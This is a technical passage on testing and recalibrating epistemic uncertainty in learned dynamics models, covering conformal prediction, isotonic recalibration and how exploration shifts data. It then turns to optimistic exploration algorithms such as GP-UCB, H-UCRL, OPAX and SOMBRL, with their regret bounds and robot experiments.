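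The intended use determines how accurate $\sigma$ has to be. A program that measures wherever $\sigma$ is largest only needs $\sigma$ to rank the inputs correctly, so a $\sigma$ that is ten times too small everywhere does no harm. A program that weighs uncertainty against reward also needs the right scale, but the user can correct a uniform error with one multiplier. When safety is at stake, a single region where $\sigma$ is far too small can cause an accident, and a multiplier large enough to correct it would make the band uselessly wide elsewhere. Adding ensemble members reduces the chance that $\sigma$ is too small by chance, but does not protect against an error that all members share. A safety-critical system therefore needs a safeguard that does not depend on the ensemble, such as the slope limit of Fiedler and colleagues.

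## Testing and rescaling the uncertainty on held-out data

No theorem gives a beta for the neural networks in common use, so users have to check the uncertainty against held-out data, measurements not used to fit the model. If the errors are larger than the uncertainty implies, users can multiply the uncertainty by a correction factor. Testing and rescaling take little computation and often improve exploration, but they do not make a model all-time well-calibrated.

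### How to run the test

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the uncertainty of a learned model of a four-legged robot. The procedure suits most dynamics models.

1. Choose independent units. Errors at neighbouring steps of a run are usually similar, so 1,000 steps from one run are much weaker evidence than one step from each of 1,000 runs. Singh counts only trajectories that do not overlap, and resamples whole trajectories to get confidence intervals. With 10,000 independent steps, a measured coverage of 68% has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. If the steps come from 20 trajectories and the errors within each trajectory rise and fall together, the standard error can be 10 points.

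2. Measure coverage at one and two sigma, the fractions of cases in which the error is at most $\sigma$ and at most $2\sigma$. A calibrated model with Gaussian errors has 68% and 95%.

3. Divide the mean absolute error by the mean $\sigma$. The target for this error-to-spread ratio is $\sqrt{2/\pi}=0.80$, because the average size of a Gaussian error is smaller than its standard deviation.

4. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between $\sigma$ and the size of the error. It is 1 if both put the cases in the same order and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Compare the result with a signal that costs nothing, such as the number of steps the model is predicting ahead.

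5. Repeat all this for each forecast length, and for each region of inputs where an error would do damage.

Measured outcomes contain noise, so the test should compare their prediction errors with the total standard deviation, $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\bar\nu^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the epistemic standard deviation and $\bar\nu^2$ is the predicted noise variance. Testing $\sigma$ alone requires the true values $f^*(x)$, which a simulator can provide. On hardware, the average of many repeated measurements can approximate the true value.

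### Good ranking and correct scale are different properties

Dividing every $\sigma$ of a calibrated Gaussian model by ten does not change how the inputs rank by $\sigma$, so the rank correlation stays the same. But the coverage of the one-$\sigma$ and two-$\sigma$ intervals falls from 68% and 95% to 8% and 16%, and the error-to-spread ratio rises from 0.80 to 8.0.

A model's uncertainty can also have the right scale on average without distinguishing easy inputs from difficult ones. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 at the easy half of the inputs and 1.5 at the difficult half, and the model reports $\sigma=0.88$ everywhere. One-sigma coverage is 68% overall, but 92% at the easy inputs and 44% at the difficult ones. Overall two-sigma coverage is 88% instead of 95%, which is one reason to test at two levels.

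Even a perfect model cannot predict the size of individual errors well, since a Gaussian error is often small by luck where its variance is large. Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026), in *POETS*, put a number on this. Let $V$ be the predicted variance, and suppose the squared error is exactly $VZ^2$, where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian independent of $V$. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the variance and the squared error is then

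$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{3+2/c^2}} ,$$

where $c$ is the standard deviation of $V$ divided by its mean. The correlation is 0.45 for $c=1$ and can never exceed $1/\sqrt3=0.577$, which is the limit that Menet and colleagues prove.

They tested an ensemble of language models that proposes candidate molecules, measured correlations of 0.47, 0.50 and 0.47 on three molecular design tasks, and concluded that the ensemble's uncertainty is close to optimally calibrated. That conclusion is too strong, because the correlations are evidence of good ranking but do not measure the scale of the uncertainty. Multiplying every $V$ by 100 would leave all three correlations unchanged.

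The limit of 0.577 applies to single errors. Summing the squared errors of many outputs averages out much of the random variation, so the limit rises to 0.98 for 45 independent outputs that share the same variance.

### A robot model with the right ranking and the wrong scale

The Robotic World Model, by Li, Krause and Hutter, is a neural network that predicts how the four-legged robot ANYmal D will move. A follow-up, RWM-U, adds an ensemble of five predictors. When a controller trains inside the model, RWM-U subtracts the ensemble's disagreement from the reward, which discourages the controller from relying on uncertain predictions.

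Singh tested the published trained version of RWM-U and also trained new versions. The public dataset contains ten 20-second episodes recorded at 50 steps per second, which yield 20 non-overlapping trajectories of 400 steps.

Over forecasts of up to 100 steps, the rank correlation between the published ensemble's disagreement and its total error across 45 state coordinates was 0.90. From 8 steps upwards, the disagreement ranked errors better than the number of steps ahead did.

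The predicted uncertainty was far too small. One-sigma coverage was 16% for one-step forecasts and 4.6% for forecasts of up to 100 steps, instead of 68%. Part of the reason is that, at each step of a long forecast, RWM-U averages its five members' predictions and feeds the average back to all of them. The members therefore always start from the same predicted state, and their disagreement reflects only the latest step, while the errors of earlier steps accumulate. Singh also let each member continue from its own predictions, which the published method does not do.

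| Ensemble | Rollout | Independent trajectories | One-sigma coverage up to 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published version | Shared average | 20 | 4.6% |
| Published version | Separate | 20 | 33% |
| Five predictors with a shared trunk, retrained | Separate | 20 | 42% |
| Three independent networks | Separate | 20 | 48% |
| Five independent networks | Separate | 4 | 60% |

Sharing a network probably explains some of the remaining gap. The five predictors have separate small output layers, but the network beneath them is common to all five and holds 89% of each predictor's parameters. Their predictions cannot differ over anything that network leaves out. On the 20 trajectories, independent networks improved the error-to-spread ratio by a factor of 1.8, but they also had more parameters in total and were trained on the data in different orders, so the comparison does not isolate the effect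 of sharing.

Even the independent networks were overconfident when predicting one step ahead, where no errors have accumulated. An error shared by all of these networks would produce this result, as would noise in the recorded states.

Singh found a separate fault in the predicted noise. Each member outputs a mean $\mu$ and a noise level $\nu$, and training draws a sample from this Gaussian and penalises its squared distance from the measurement $y$. The expected penalty is

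$$(\mu-y)^2+\nu^2 ,$$

which is smallest at $\nu=0$ however noisy the data are. On artificial data with known noise, this loss produced noise levels 22 times too low, while the usual Gaussian likelihood recovered the right level to within 2%. RWM-U's penalty ignores the predicted noise, so this fault does not explain the low coverage of the disagreement. But the follow-up had read the low values as a sign that the environment is nearly free of randomness, and they are no evidence for that.

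### What rescaling restored

No single constant can rescale the published ensemble's disagreement to give 68% coverage at every forecast length, because the factor needed is 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps. Singh therefore computed a separate multiplier for each forecast length from nine episodes and tested them on the tenth.

Rescaling brought one-sigma coverage to within ten percentage points of 68% at every length. Two-sigma coverage at 100 steps reached 84% instead of 95%, because large errors were more common than in a Gaussian distribution, and rescaling changes the width of the error distribution but not its shape.

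Results were worse for retrained models on episodes they had not seen in training. Only 72 of 180 individual tests came out calibrated. Coverage at 100 steps, pooled over all held-out episodes, was 67%, which is almost exactly right, but coverage in single episodes was often too high or too low.

The study covers one robot with one gait on flat ground. Nobody recorded which data the published version was trained on, so it may have been tested on its own training episodes. Singh did not train a controller, so we don't know how much the wrong scale matters for RWM-U's purpose. A constant error in scale would be harmless there, because the user can adjust the weight of the penalty, but an error that grows sixfold with the forecast length is harder to correct.

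### One multiplier from held-out ratios

The simplest repair with a guarantee is split conformal prediction, which sets the multiplier from ranks. The user fits a model on one part of the data, freezes it, and computes for each of $n$ held-out cases the ratio

$$r_i=\frac{|y_i-\mu(x_i)|}{\sigma(x_i)} .$$

For coverage $1-\alpha$, the multiplier is the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ ratios, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up. With 99 ratios and a target of 95%, this is the 95th smallest.

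*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) reviews the argument. If the 99 held-out cases and one new case are exchangeable, every ordering of them is equally likely, so, ignoring ties, the new case's ratio is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. With probability 95% its rank is at most 95, in which case it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the other 99 ratios. This holds even if the errors are not Gaussian and the model is poor, although a poor model gets wide intervals.

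The 95% coverage is an average over possible held-out sets. With 99 held-out cases, the actual coverage varies by about two percentage points from set to set, and it is below 91% for one set in 20.

Stricter guarantees need far more data. Suppose a band has to hold at all 1,000 steps of a run, with a total failure probability of 5%. Dividing this equally among the steps allows each a failure probability of 1 in 20,000. The rank argument then requires at least 19,999 held-out cases. With exactly 19,999, the multiplier is the largest ratio among them, and with fewer, the only valid multiplier is infinite.

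Treating each whole run as one case requires far fewer cases. The user records the largest ratio in each of 99 runs and takes the 95th smallest of these maxima. The resulting band holds at all 1,000 steps of one new run with probability 95%. With only 19 runs, the user can get the same probability by taking the largest maximum. But the new run has to be exchangeable with the old ones, which generally means it uses the same controller under the same conditions.

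### Choosing beta from residuals

Such a multiplier is unsuitable as beta because residuals contain noise, while beta is supposed to multiply only the epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the walking robot's model is perfectly calibrated and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. Half of the held-out measurements come from a well-tried setting with $\sigma=0.03$, and the other half from an untried one with $\sigma=0.64$.

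At the well-tried setting, the noise alone makes the typical ratio about 10. The 95% multiplier from the pooled ratios is therefore about 17, although 1.96 would be enough to cover $f^*(x)$ at either setting. At the untried setting, the band would have a half-width of 11 decimetres per second.

Dividing by the total standard deviation instead gives a multiplier close to 1.96. The resulting interval is correct for the next measurement, but this method hardly tests the epistemic part of the uncertainty. If the mean at the well-tried setting were wrong by 0.1, more than three times the epistemic uncertainty, one-sigma coverage of the measurements there would fall only from 68% to 66%, and detecting that drop would take well over 1,000 independent measurements.

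A multiplier for $f^*$ therefore requires held-out cases in which the noise is negligible or averaged out. Even then, the multiplier applies only to new cases like the held-out ones.

### Recalibrating the whole predicted distribution

A single multiplier widens all intervals by the same factor. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, instead correct each probability level separately. Their method adjusts the cumulative distribution $F_x(y)$, the predicted probability that the outcome at $x$ is at most $y$.

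1. For each held-out case, compute the level $p_i=F_{x_i}(y_i)$ at which the actual outcome fell.
2. For each level $p$, compute the fraction of held-out cases with $p_i\le p$. A calibrated model gives a fraction close to $p$.
3. Fit an increasing function $R$ to these fractions. Kuleshov and colleagues recommend isotonic regression, which assumes only that the function never decreases.
4. Replace every prediction $F_x(y)$ by $R(F_x(y))$.

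For example, if only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the model's 95% level, the method relabels that level as 80%. With enough independent data from one fixed distribution, the corrected probabilities match the observed frequencies.

Kuleshov and colleagues tested this on eight datasets of 194 to 8,192 examples, averaging over five random splits. Their calibration error is the sum of squared gaps between stated and observed frequencies. The error fell on all eight datasets for a Bayesian neural network, for example from 0.205 to 0.017 on one and from 0.134 to 0.057 on another. For Bayesian linear regression, it fell on six and rose slightly on two.

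The function $R$ depends on the probability level but not on the input $x$, so it cannot correct a model whose uncertainty is too small in one region and too large in another.

### Recalibration inside a learning loop

*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to dynamics models. After each round of experience, the program splits all its data into a training set and a calibration set. It refits the model on the training set, fits $R$ on the calibration set, and plans with the corrected model. When the state has several coordinates, it fits a separate $R$ for each.

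The first experiment tested recalibration in a bandit algorithm that assumes the reward is a linear function of the inputs. Recalibration made no difference on two artificial problems where the reward is linear. On four real datasets, where the assumption may not hold, it raised the average reward over 2,000 rounds from 208 to 604, from 558 to 678, from 131 to 199 and from 1,429 to 1,676. The last difference is within the reported error margins.

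In a simulated shop with perishable goods, recalibration reduced losses from waste and unmet demand from 20,506 to 16,793 units. This is an 18% reduction, although the text of Malik and colleagues' paper gives 14%. Waste more than doubled, but shortages fell by almost half. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the recalibrated model reached nearly the best known performance after about 180,000 steps. Malik and colleagues report that this is half the data the previous leading method needed.

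These results show that recalibration can help a learner whose model is wrong, but not that the resulting bands contain the true dynamics. Malik and colleagues also point out that an uncalibrated model may work just as well if it ranks the available actions correctly.

When there are very few measurements, a program can hold them out one at a time. *Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation Improves Bayesian Optimization* (Deshpande and Kuleshov, 2021) refits a Gaussian process without each measurement in turn and compares the prediction with the measurement left out. The program can then widen its intervals after surprising results.

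The walking robot measured 1.0 and 0.6 at its two settings, and predicting the first result from the second gives an error of 0.9 total standard deviations. If it had measured 10 and $-10$, the error would have been nearly 11 total standard deviations.

Deshpande and Kuleshov illustrate the benefit on a standard one-dimensional test function, starting from three points that miss the global minimum. The uncorrected program's intervals were too narrow, and it stayed at a local minimum near 0.2. The corrected program widened its intervals, immediately sampled the unexplored region between 0.6 and 0.9, and found the global minimum there. When the starting points were close to the global minimum, the two programs performed similarly.

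### Separate multipliers for separate regions

Local conformal prediction uses a separate multiplier for each region of inputs. The program divides the inputs into regions using one part of the held-out data, then applies the rank argument within each region to the other part. Coverage of 95% then holds on average within each region, provided the new case is exchangeable with the held-out ones. This method requires more data, since every region needs at least 19 cases of its own.

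*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration* (Marques and Berenson, 2024) groups similar states and commands into regions. This needs data from the place where the robot will operate, so a car would have to drive along a road before the program could learn which stretches are icy. Marques and Berenson's 2026 method adds camera images and can use data from other places that look similar. It assumes that ice that looks the same is equally slippery everywhere. They tested both methods on a simulated point mass.

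Smaller regions do not fully solve the problem. Marques and Berenson cite a proof that, without assumptions about the distribution, no finite dataset can guarantee coverage at every input unless the prediction regions contain every possible outcome. A band that holds at all inputs therefore depends on an assumption about how $f^*$ behaves between the data, such as the norm bound $B$.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) uses conformal prediction to set the size of a set of plausible dynamics, and a robot arm then plans against the worst prediction in that set. The method also filters out physically implausible predictions, which would make safe actions look dangerous. In hardware tests, the failure rate fell from 44% to 13%. This is good evidence that the system is useful, but a failure rate does not measure how often the set contains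 the true dynamics.

### Recalibrating as the data arrive

All the methods so far assume that new cases resemble the held-out ones. *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov, 2023) drops this assumption and allows any bounded sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent.

Their algorithm divides the probabilities from 0 to 1 into $M$ intervals and assigns each interval a forecaster for yes-or-no events. When the base model gives a probability that the outcome is at most $y$, the forecaster for that interval replaces it with its own estimate. Once the outcome is known, forecaster $j$ records whether it fell at or below the model's $j/M$ quantile and updates its estimate. The estimates are partly random so that an opponent cannot exploit them.

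Calibration alone is too weak a goal, because a program could achieve 95% coverage by giving an infinitely wide interval in 19 rounds out of 20 and an empty one in the twentieth. Deshpande and colleagues therefore also prove that, in the long run, the corrected forecasts score at most slightly worse than the originals on a standard measure of forecast quality. In their experiments, calibration error fell on all four datasets, for example from 0.251 to 0.052 when predicting the number of comments on Facebook posts.

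The guarantee covers only long-run frequencies, so intervals can fail in many consecutive rounds if later rounds compensate. It therefore doesn't protect a robot from falling during those rounds. The proven rate is also slow. Ignoring constants, the bound for the version that Deshpande and colleagues recommend takes about 160,000 rounds to bring the calibration error down to 0.1, which is 0.05 above a tolerance of 0.05.

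### Why exploration defeats the repairs

A learner that plans with a recalibrated model changes the distribution that the recalibration depends on. Suppose 95% of the held-out cases come from familiar states, where $\sigma$ is right, and 5% from unfamiliar ones, where it is ten times too small. The multiplier on $\sigma$ that gives 95% coverage overall is then about 2.6, which covers 99% of the familiar cases but only 20% of the unfamiliar ones.

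If the next controller spends half its time in the unfamiliar states, coverage falls from 95% to 60%. An exploring program goes to such states on purpose. A program that looks for high rewards can end up there too, because model errors can make unfamiliar states look better than they are.

Stanton, Maddox and Wilson (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets*, name this kind of shift in the inputs, along with wrong model assumptions, as a reason why outcomes with low probability under the model occur regularly. *Online Calibrated and Conformal Prediction Improves Bayesian Optimization* (2024) warns that calibration is hard to maintain when the data depend on the learner's own actions.

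Malik and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the states a controller visits gives the correct value for that controller. But before running a new controller, the program has no data from it with which to test that calibration.

Collecting new runs after every update would restore exchangeability, but it would take many runs. Suppose a program updates a robot's controller 100 times and allows a total failure probability of 5%. If it divides this equally, each update may fail with probability 0.0005, which requires at least 1,999 new runs per update, or nearly 200,000 runs for calibration alone. The resulting guarantee would still cover only the states visited in one further run of each controller, whereas an all-time well-calibrated model covers all inputs, including those that a planner considers and rejects.

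### Evidence a user can still ask for

Held-out tests can show that a model is badly overconfident, and they can limit how often a fixed system fails under fixed conditions. For a model that will guide exploration or a safety decision, it is reasonable to ask for the following:

- Test runs from the controller that will actually be used, recorded after the model and its multipliers were final. The developers should state the number of independent runs next to every result, and decide on the pass mark before seeing the data.
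- Coverage at one and two sigma for each forecast length and each dangerous region, with the worst figure as well as the average.
- A test against known true values of $f^*$, in a simulator or with repeated measurements. Without one, good coverage may come almost entirely from the noise estimate.
- Coverage on each new batch of data before the program learns from it. A drop after a change of controller is a direct sign of a shift in the inputs.
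- The number of runs in which the band failed at any step. If it never fails in 59 independent runs, the failure rate for such runs is below 5% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure.

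## Using the confidence set to explore

An exploring program has to decide when an uncertain option is worth a trial. The usual rule is to try the input with the highest upper limit of the confidence band,

$$x_{n+1} = \arg\max_x \; \mu_n(x)+\beta_n\,\sigma_n(x) .$$

Srinivas and colleagues named this rule GP-UCB, for Gaussian process upper confidence bound. The rule is optimistic because the program acts as if the most favourable function in the plausible set were the true one. The program can discover that an option is worse than its upper limit by trying it, and then lower the limit, but if an upper limit is too low, the program may never try the option and so never discover the error.

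### An example with two options

Option A has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Option B has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.15, but its true value is 0.75.

With $\beta=1$, the upper limits are 0.62 for A and 0.55 for B, so the program tries A. Further trials of A don't change B's limit. If A's true value is 0.60, A's limit settles near 0.60, still above B's, so the program never tries B and loses 0.15 in every round. With $\beta=3$, the limits are 0.66 for A and 0.85 for B, so the program tries B first.

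B's true value lies 2.33 standard deviations above its mean, so the band contains it only if $\beta$ is at least 2.33. The program chooses B whenever $\beta$ exceeds 1.54, so with $\beta=2$ it makes the right choice even though the band misses B's true value.

Suppose the walking robot can use any setting from 0 to 5 after its two trials. The greedy rule picks 0.2, next to a setting the robot has already tried. With $\beta=2$ the next trial is at about 0.9, between the two earlier ones, and with $\beta=3$ it is at about 3.9, far from both.

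### The regret bound

The regret of a round is the difference between the function's best possible value and its value at the chosen input. Let $x^*$ be the best input and $x_n$ the input chosen in round $n$ using the band computed from the earlier rounds.

1. The upper limit at $x^*$ is valid, so $f^*(x^*) \le \mu_{n-1}(x^*)+\beta_{n-1}\sigma_{n-1}(x^*)$.
2. The program chose the highest upper limit, so the right-hand side is at most $\mu_{n-1}(x_n)+\beta_{n-1}\sigma_{n-1}(x_n)$.
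3. The lower limit at $x_n$ is valid, so $f^*(x_n) \ge \mu_{n-1}(x_n)-\beta_{n-1}\sigma_{n-1}(x_n)$.

Subtracting gives a regret of at most $2\beta_{n-1}\sigma_{n-1}(x_n)$, the full width of the band at the chosen input. To add up $N$ rounds, replace each beta by the largest one, $\beta_N$, and use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$\sum_{n=1}^N \sigma_{n-1}(x_n) \le \sqrt{N\sum_{n=1}^N \sigma_{n-1}^2(x_n)} .$$

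The information gain limits the sum of squares. If $k(x,x)\le 1$, each $\sigma^2$ is at most $\log(1+\sigma^2/\lambda^2)$ divided by $\log(1+1/\lambda^2)$, and half the sum of these logarithms is at most $\gamma_N$. The total regret is therefore at most

$$R_N \le 2\beta_N\sqrt{\frac{2N\gamma_N}{\log(1+1/\lambda^2)}} .$$

Only steps 1 and 3 use calibration. Step 1 needs a valid band at $x^*$, and because nobody knows $x^*$ in advance, the guarantee has to cover all inputs. An error in step 3 is less serious, because the program measures at $x_n$ and can correct it. The limit on the sum of the sigmas uses only the Gaussian process formulas, so it holds even if the kernel is wrong. A badly calibrated program therefore becomes confident as quickly as a well-calibrated one, whether or not it has found the best input.

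The bound is very loose at practical sample sizes. With $B=1$, $R=\lambda=0.1$, $\gamma_N=20$ and $\beta_N=7.8$, it allows a total regret of about 1,450 after 1,000 rounds, while no rule could exceed 2,000 because a function of norm 1 takes values between $-1$ and 1. The growth rate is more informative. Since $\beta_N$ grows like $\sqrt{\gamma_N}$, the bound on average regret per round falls like $\gamma_N/\sqrt N$, the same rate as the typical half-width of the band.

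### Unknown dynamics and hallucinated controls

A robot that learns its own dynamics picks a controller for a whole episode. To choose optimistically, it looks for the controller and plausible dynamics $f\in\mathcal{M}_n$ that together give the highest predicted reward, but searching over functions directly is usually intractable.

H-UCRL, the algorithm of Curi and colleagues, turns this search into an ordinary control problem. At every input $z$, which consists of a state $s$ and a motor command, it writes the next state as

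$$\mu_n(z)+\beta_n\,\sigma_n(z)\,\eta(s)+\text{noise} ,$$

where $\eta(s)$ has one number between $-1$ and 1 for each state coordinate. These numbers are called hallucinated controls. The planner chooses them together with the motor commands, as if the robot could pick its luck within the band. On the real robot, only the motor commands are executed.

Suppose a cart should move as far as possible in one step, and $\beta=2$. A familiar command has a predicted distance of 0.50 with $\sigma=0.01$, and an unfamiliar one has 0.45 with $\sigma=0.10$. With $\eta=1$, the distances become 0.52 and 0.65, so the planner picks the unfamiliar command. If the cart actually moves 0.40, the true $\eta$ was $-0.25$. After refitting, the unfamiliar command might have a mean of 0.41 and a $\sigma$ of 0.03. Its best case is then 0.47, so the planner returns to the familiar command.

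If the band is valid, some choice of $\eta$ reproduces the true dynamics exactly. The planner's highest predicted reward is therefore at least the actual reward of the best controller, as in step 1 of the regret argument. The regret of an episode is then at most the chosen controller's predicted reward minus its actual reward.

The extra controls make planning harder. For the simulated humanoid in *SOMBRL*, the planner would have to choose 88 numbers at every step instead of 21.

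### How errors compound over an episode

In a bandit, a prediction error of 0.01 reduces the reward by about 0.01. In an episode, the error also changes the starting point of the next step. If each step adds an error of 0.01 and the dynamics multiply existing errors by 1.2, the predicted state can be off by 0.26 after 10 steps and by 455 after 50. If the dynamics shrink errors by a factor of 0.8, the total never exceeds 0.05.

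Hallucinated controls make the worst case worse. Because $\sigma_n$ varies between states, two nearby states can receive quite different optimistic shifts, so the factor by which a step can multiply an error contains $\beta$. The bounds for sub-Gaussian noise, like the performance bound of Rothfuss and colleagues, therefore contain $\beta^T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. With $\beta=5$ and $T=10$, $\beta^T$ is almost 10 million.

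The SOMBRL paper by Sukhija and colleagues summarises the regret bound of H-UCRL as growing like $\sqrt{\gamma_N^T N}$ over $N$ episodes of $T$ steps. With one state coordinate, one motor command and a Matérn kernel with $\nu=5/2$, the bound grows more slowly than $N$ only if an episode has at most three steps.

Gaussian noise allows a much better bound. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, a predicted next state of 0.50 and a true mean of 0.52 give almost the same distribution of next states. The expected future rewards can differ by at most about 0.02/0.10, or 20%, of the largest possible future reward. Each step adds an error of this kind instead of multiplying the earlier errors, so the bound grows only like a power of $T$. The bound becomes useless as the noise goes to zero, even though a robot with less noise is usually easier to control.

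### Exploring for information with OPAX

H-UCRL learns the dynamics only where they matter for its reward. OPAX has no reward at first. Its aim is a model good enough for tasks that the user specifies later. In each episode it looks for the controller that maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\sum_j \log\big(1+\sigma_{n,j}^2(z_t)/\lambda^2\big) ,$$

where $j$ numbers the state coordinates. Half of this sum is an upper bound on the information that the episode provides about $f^*$. A coordinate whose epistemic uncertainty equals the noise level contributes 0.69, and one with a tenth of that uncertainty contributes 0.01.

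The program has to steer to an uncertain state through dynamics it doesn't know. OPAX uses the hallucinated controls to plan as if the true dynamics were the plausible ones that would lead to the most information.

Sukhija and colleagues prove that if the model is all-time well-calibrated, the information still available in an episode is at most of order

$$\beta_N\,T^{3/2}\sqrt{C_N/N} ,$$

where $C_N$ is the largest possible sum of squared uncertainties over $N$ episodes. For Gaussian processes with Gaussian noise, a similar bound with $\gamma_N$ limits the largest squared uncertainty that any controller can expect to meet. For kernels whose information gain grows only like a power of $\log N$, they also show that the uncertainty goes to zero at every state the robot can reach. Their printed proof of this last result assumes that failure probabilities tending to zero have a finite sum, which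 is false for $1/n$. Choosing $1/n^2$ repairs it.

They also prove that the finished model is good enough for later tasks, with an error of order

$$\beta_N^{3/2}\,T^{11/4}(\gamma_N/N)^{1/4} .$$

Halving this error would take 16 times as many episodes, even if $\beta_N$ and $\gamma_N$ stopped growing. The guarantee applies to a controller planned for the least favourable plausible dynamics, but the experiments on later tasks used controllers planned with the mean prediction.

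The experiments compared OPAX with random commands and with two other methods that seek uncertain states, one of which plans using the mean prediction while the other averages over sampled trajectories. The tasks ranged from a pendulum to a robot arm with four movable blocks.

- On the pendulum, over ten random seeds, all three directed methods reduced the uncertainty faster than random commands. They performed about equally with a Gaussian process, and OPAX was slightly faster with an ensemble.
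- In the mountain car task, where a weak engine has to build up momentum to climb a hill, a model learned from random commands was not good enough to reach the goal.
- OPAX matched H-UCRL on tasks for which H-UCRL had trained, and did far better on three for which it had not.
- On the three block tasks (picking up, throwing and flipping), OPAX was on a par with the best alternative, with three seeds each.

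This is good evidence for seeking out uncertainty, but weak evidence for the hallucinated controls, because planning on the mean prediction came close to OPAX on most tasks. The SOMBRL paper later proved that mean planning is enough for pure exploration. Its bound is also better in one respect, because it limits $\sigma$ instead of $\sigma^2$. If we ignore the information gain, running 100 times as many episodes reduces the newer bound on $\sigma$ by a factor of 10 and the older one by a factor of about 3.

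### Adding the uncertainty to the reward

SOMBRL drops the hallucinated controls altogether. It plans with the mean prediction and maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(r(z_t)+w_n\,\lVert\sigma_n(z_t)\rVert\Big) ,$$

where $r$ is the reward, $w_n$ is the bonus weight and the norm combines the uncertainties of all state coordinates. With $w_n=0$ this is greedy planning, and with a very large $w_n$ it is pure exploration. The user needs only one extra term in the reward and can keep the existing planner.

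This still counts as optimism. Let $J(\pi,f)$ be the expected reward of a controller $\pi$ under dynamics $f$, and $S_n(\pi,f)$ the expected sum of uncertainties along its path. If the band is valid and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\lambda$, the argument about overlapping distributions gives

$$|J(\pi,f^*)-J(\pi,\mu_n)| \le w_n\,S_n(\pi,\mu_n) , \qquad w_n = C\,T\,(1+\sqrt{d})\,\beta_n/\lambda .$$

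Here $d$ is the number of state coordinates and $C$ is an upper limit on both the reward per step and the uncertainty. The predicted reward plus the bonus is therefore at least the true reward, for every controller simultaneously.

The remaining steps resemble the bandit proof, but the regret of an episode is at most $(2w_n+w_n^2)\,S_n(\pi_n,f^*)$. The square appears because the planner adds up the bonus along the predicted path, and relating this to the real path takes a second application of the same inequality. Summing over episodes gives a regret of order

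$$T^3\,\gamma_N^{3/2}\sqrt N .$$

Sukhija and colleagues acknowledge that Kakade and colleagues (2020) have a bound smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{\gamma_N}$, for an algorithm that is much harder to run. For sub-Gaussian noise, they replace the mean prediction with a nearby function of norm at most $B$, which removes the power $\beta^T$ of the H-UCRL bound. Each step can still multiply an error by up to $L$, so the weight contains $L^{T-1}$ and the regret bound contains $L^{2(T-1)}$, which is about 58 million for $L=1.2$ and $T=50$.

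Even the bound for Gaussian noise gives little information about realistic experiments. With a Matérn kernel, the bound grows more slowly than $N$ only if the smoothness $\nu$ exceeds the number of inputs, counting states and commands. With a squared exponential kernel, three state coordinates and one command, $\gamma_N^{3/2}$ can grow like $(\log N)^{7.5}$. The bound on the average regret then starts to fall only after about 3 million episodes, whereas the toy racing car in the same paper learned to park in 20 episodes.

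### What the SOMBRL experiments found

With Gaussian processes, SOMBRL learned better than H-UCRL on the pendulum and the mountain car, and both did better than the greedy methods. SOMBRL trained in 30 minutes on the pendulum and 14 on the mountain car, while H-UCRL took 90 and 32. Sukhija and colleagues suspect that H-UCRL did worse because its planning problem is hard to solve, in which case the optimiser would be at fault rather than the principle. The program also refitted the kernel during these runs, which the guarantee does not cover.

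With ensembles, the benefit of the bonus depended mostly on the reward. In mountain car and a pole-balancing task, both with rewards only near the goal, the versions with the bonus succeeded and the greedy versions failed. In Venture, a video game with rare rewards, the standard method DREAMER scored nothing without the bonus but did score with it. On most other image-based tasks, the two versions performed about equally.

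On two of them, Reacher Hard and Finger Turn Hard, the bonus slowed learning. Sukhija and colleagues think a smaller weight would have been enough there. In their conclusion, they still claim the best performance "in all cases", which the results in their appendix contradict.

The racing car had to reach its parking position with a drifting turn. In simulation, the bonus was unnecessary when the reward increased steadily as the car got closer to the target. On the real car, with a reward only near the target, the greedy method succeeded in one of five attempts, and in the other four the car stayed at its starting position. The version with the bonus learned the manoeuvre.

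### Why the bonus has to be epistemic

The model's prediction error is an alternative bonus that needs no ensemble. But this error includes the noise, so it can keep rewarding the program for visiting states that the model has already learned, as Caron and colleagues point out.

An exploration bonus that never shrinks to zero changes the task permanently, because the best controller for reward plus bonus may not be the best one for reward alone. For a Bayesian learner with a suitable prior, a bonus based on information gain does shrink to zero, so the value of each controller approaches its value in the original task.

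The bonus can take a long time to shrink. For a function of smoothness 2, the rate that Caron and colleagues give implies that collecting 100 times as much data reduces the bonus by a factor of 3.2 with four inputs, but only 1.5 with 20 inputs.

### Unknown rewards

Sometimes the reward is unknown too. In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) study a robot that learns what its user wants from comparisons between pairs of short movements. Their planner adds three bonuses to the predicted reward, for uncertainty about the reward, the dynamics and the value of the plan's final state. The method also chooses comparisons optimistically, favoring pairs with high predicted reward and high reward uncertainty.

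The tests covered ten simulated manipulation tasks, with 5 to 15 seeds each. A program answered the comparisons using the true reward. The table shows success rates averaged over all of training, so they also measure how quickly the robot learned.

| Task | UBP2 | Same method without optimism |
|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 97.8% | 95.6% |
| Open a drawer | 77.7% | 43.7% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 36.4% | 1.1% |
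| Hammer a nail | 29.9% | 14.8% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 76.1% | 62.6% |

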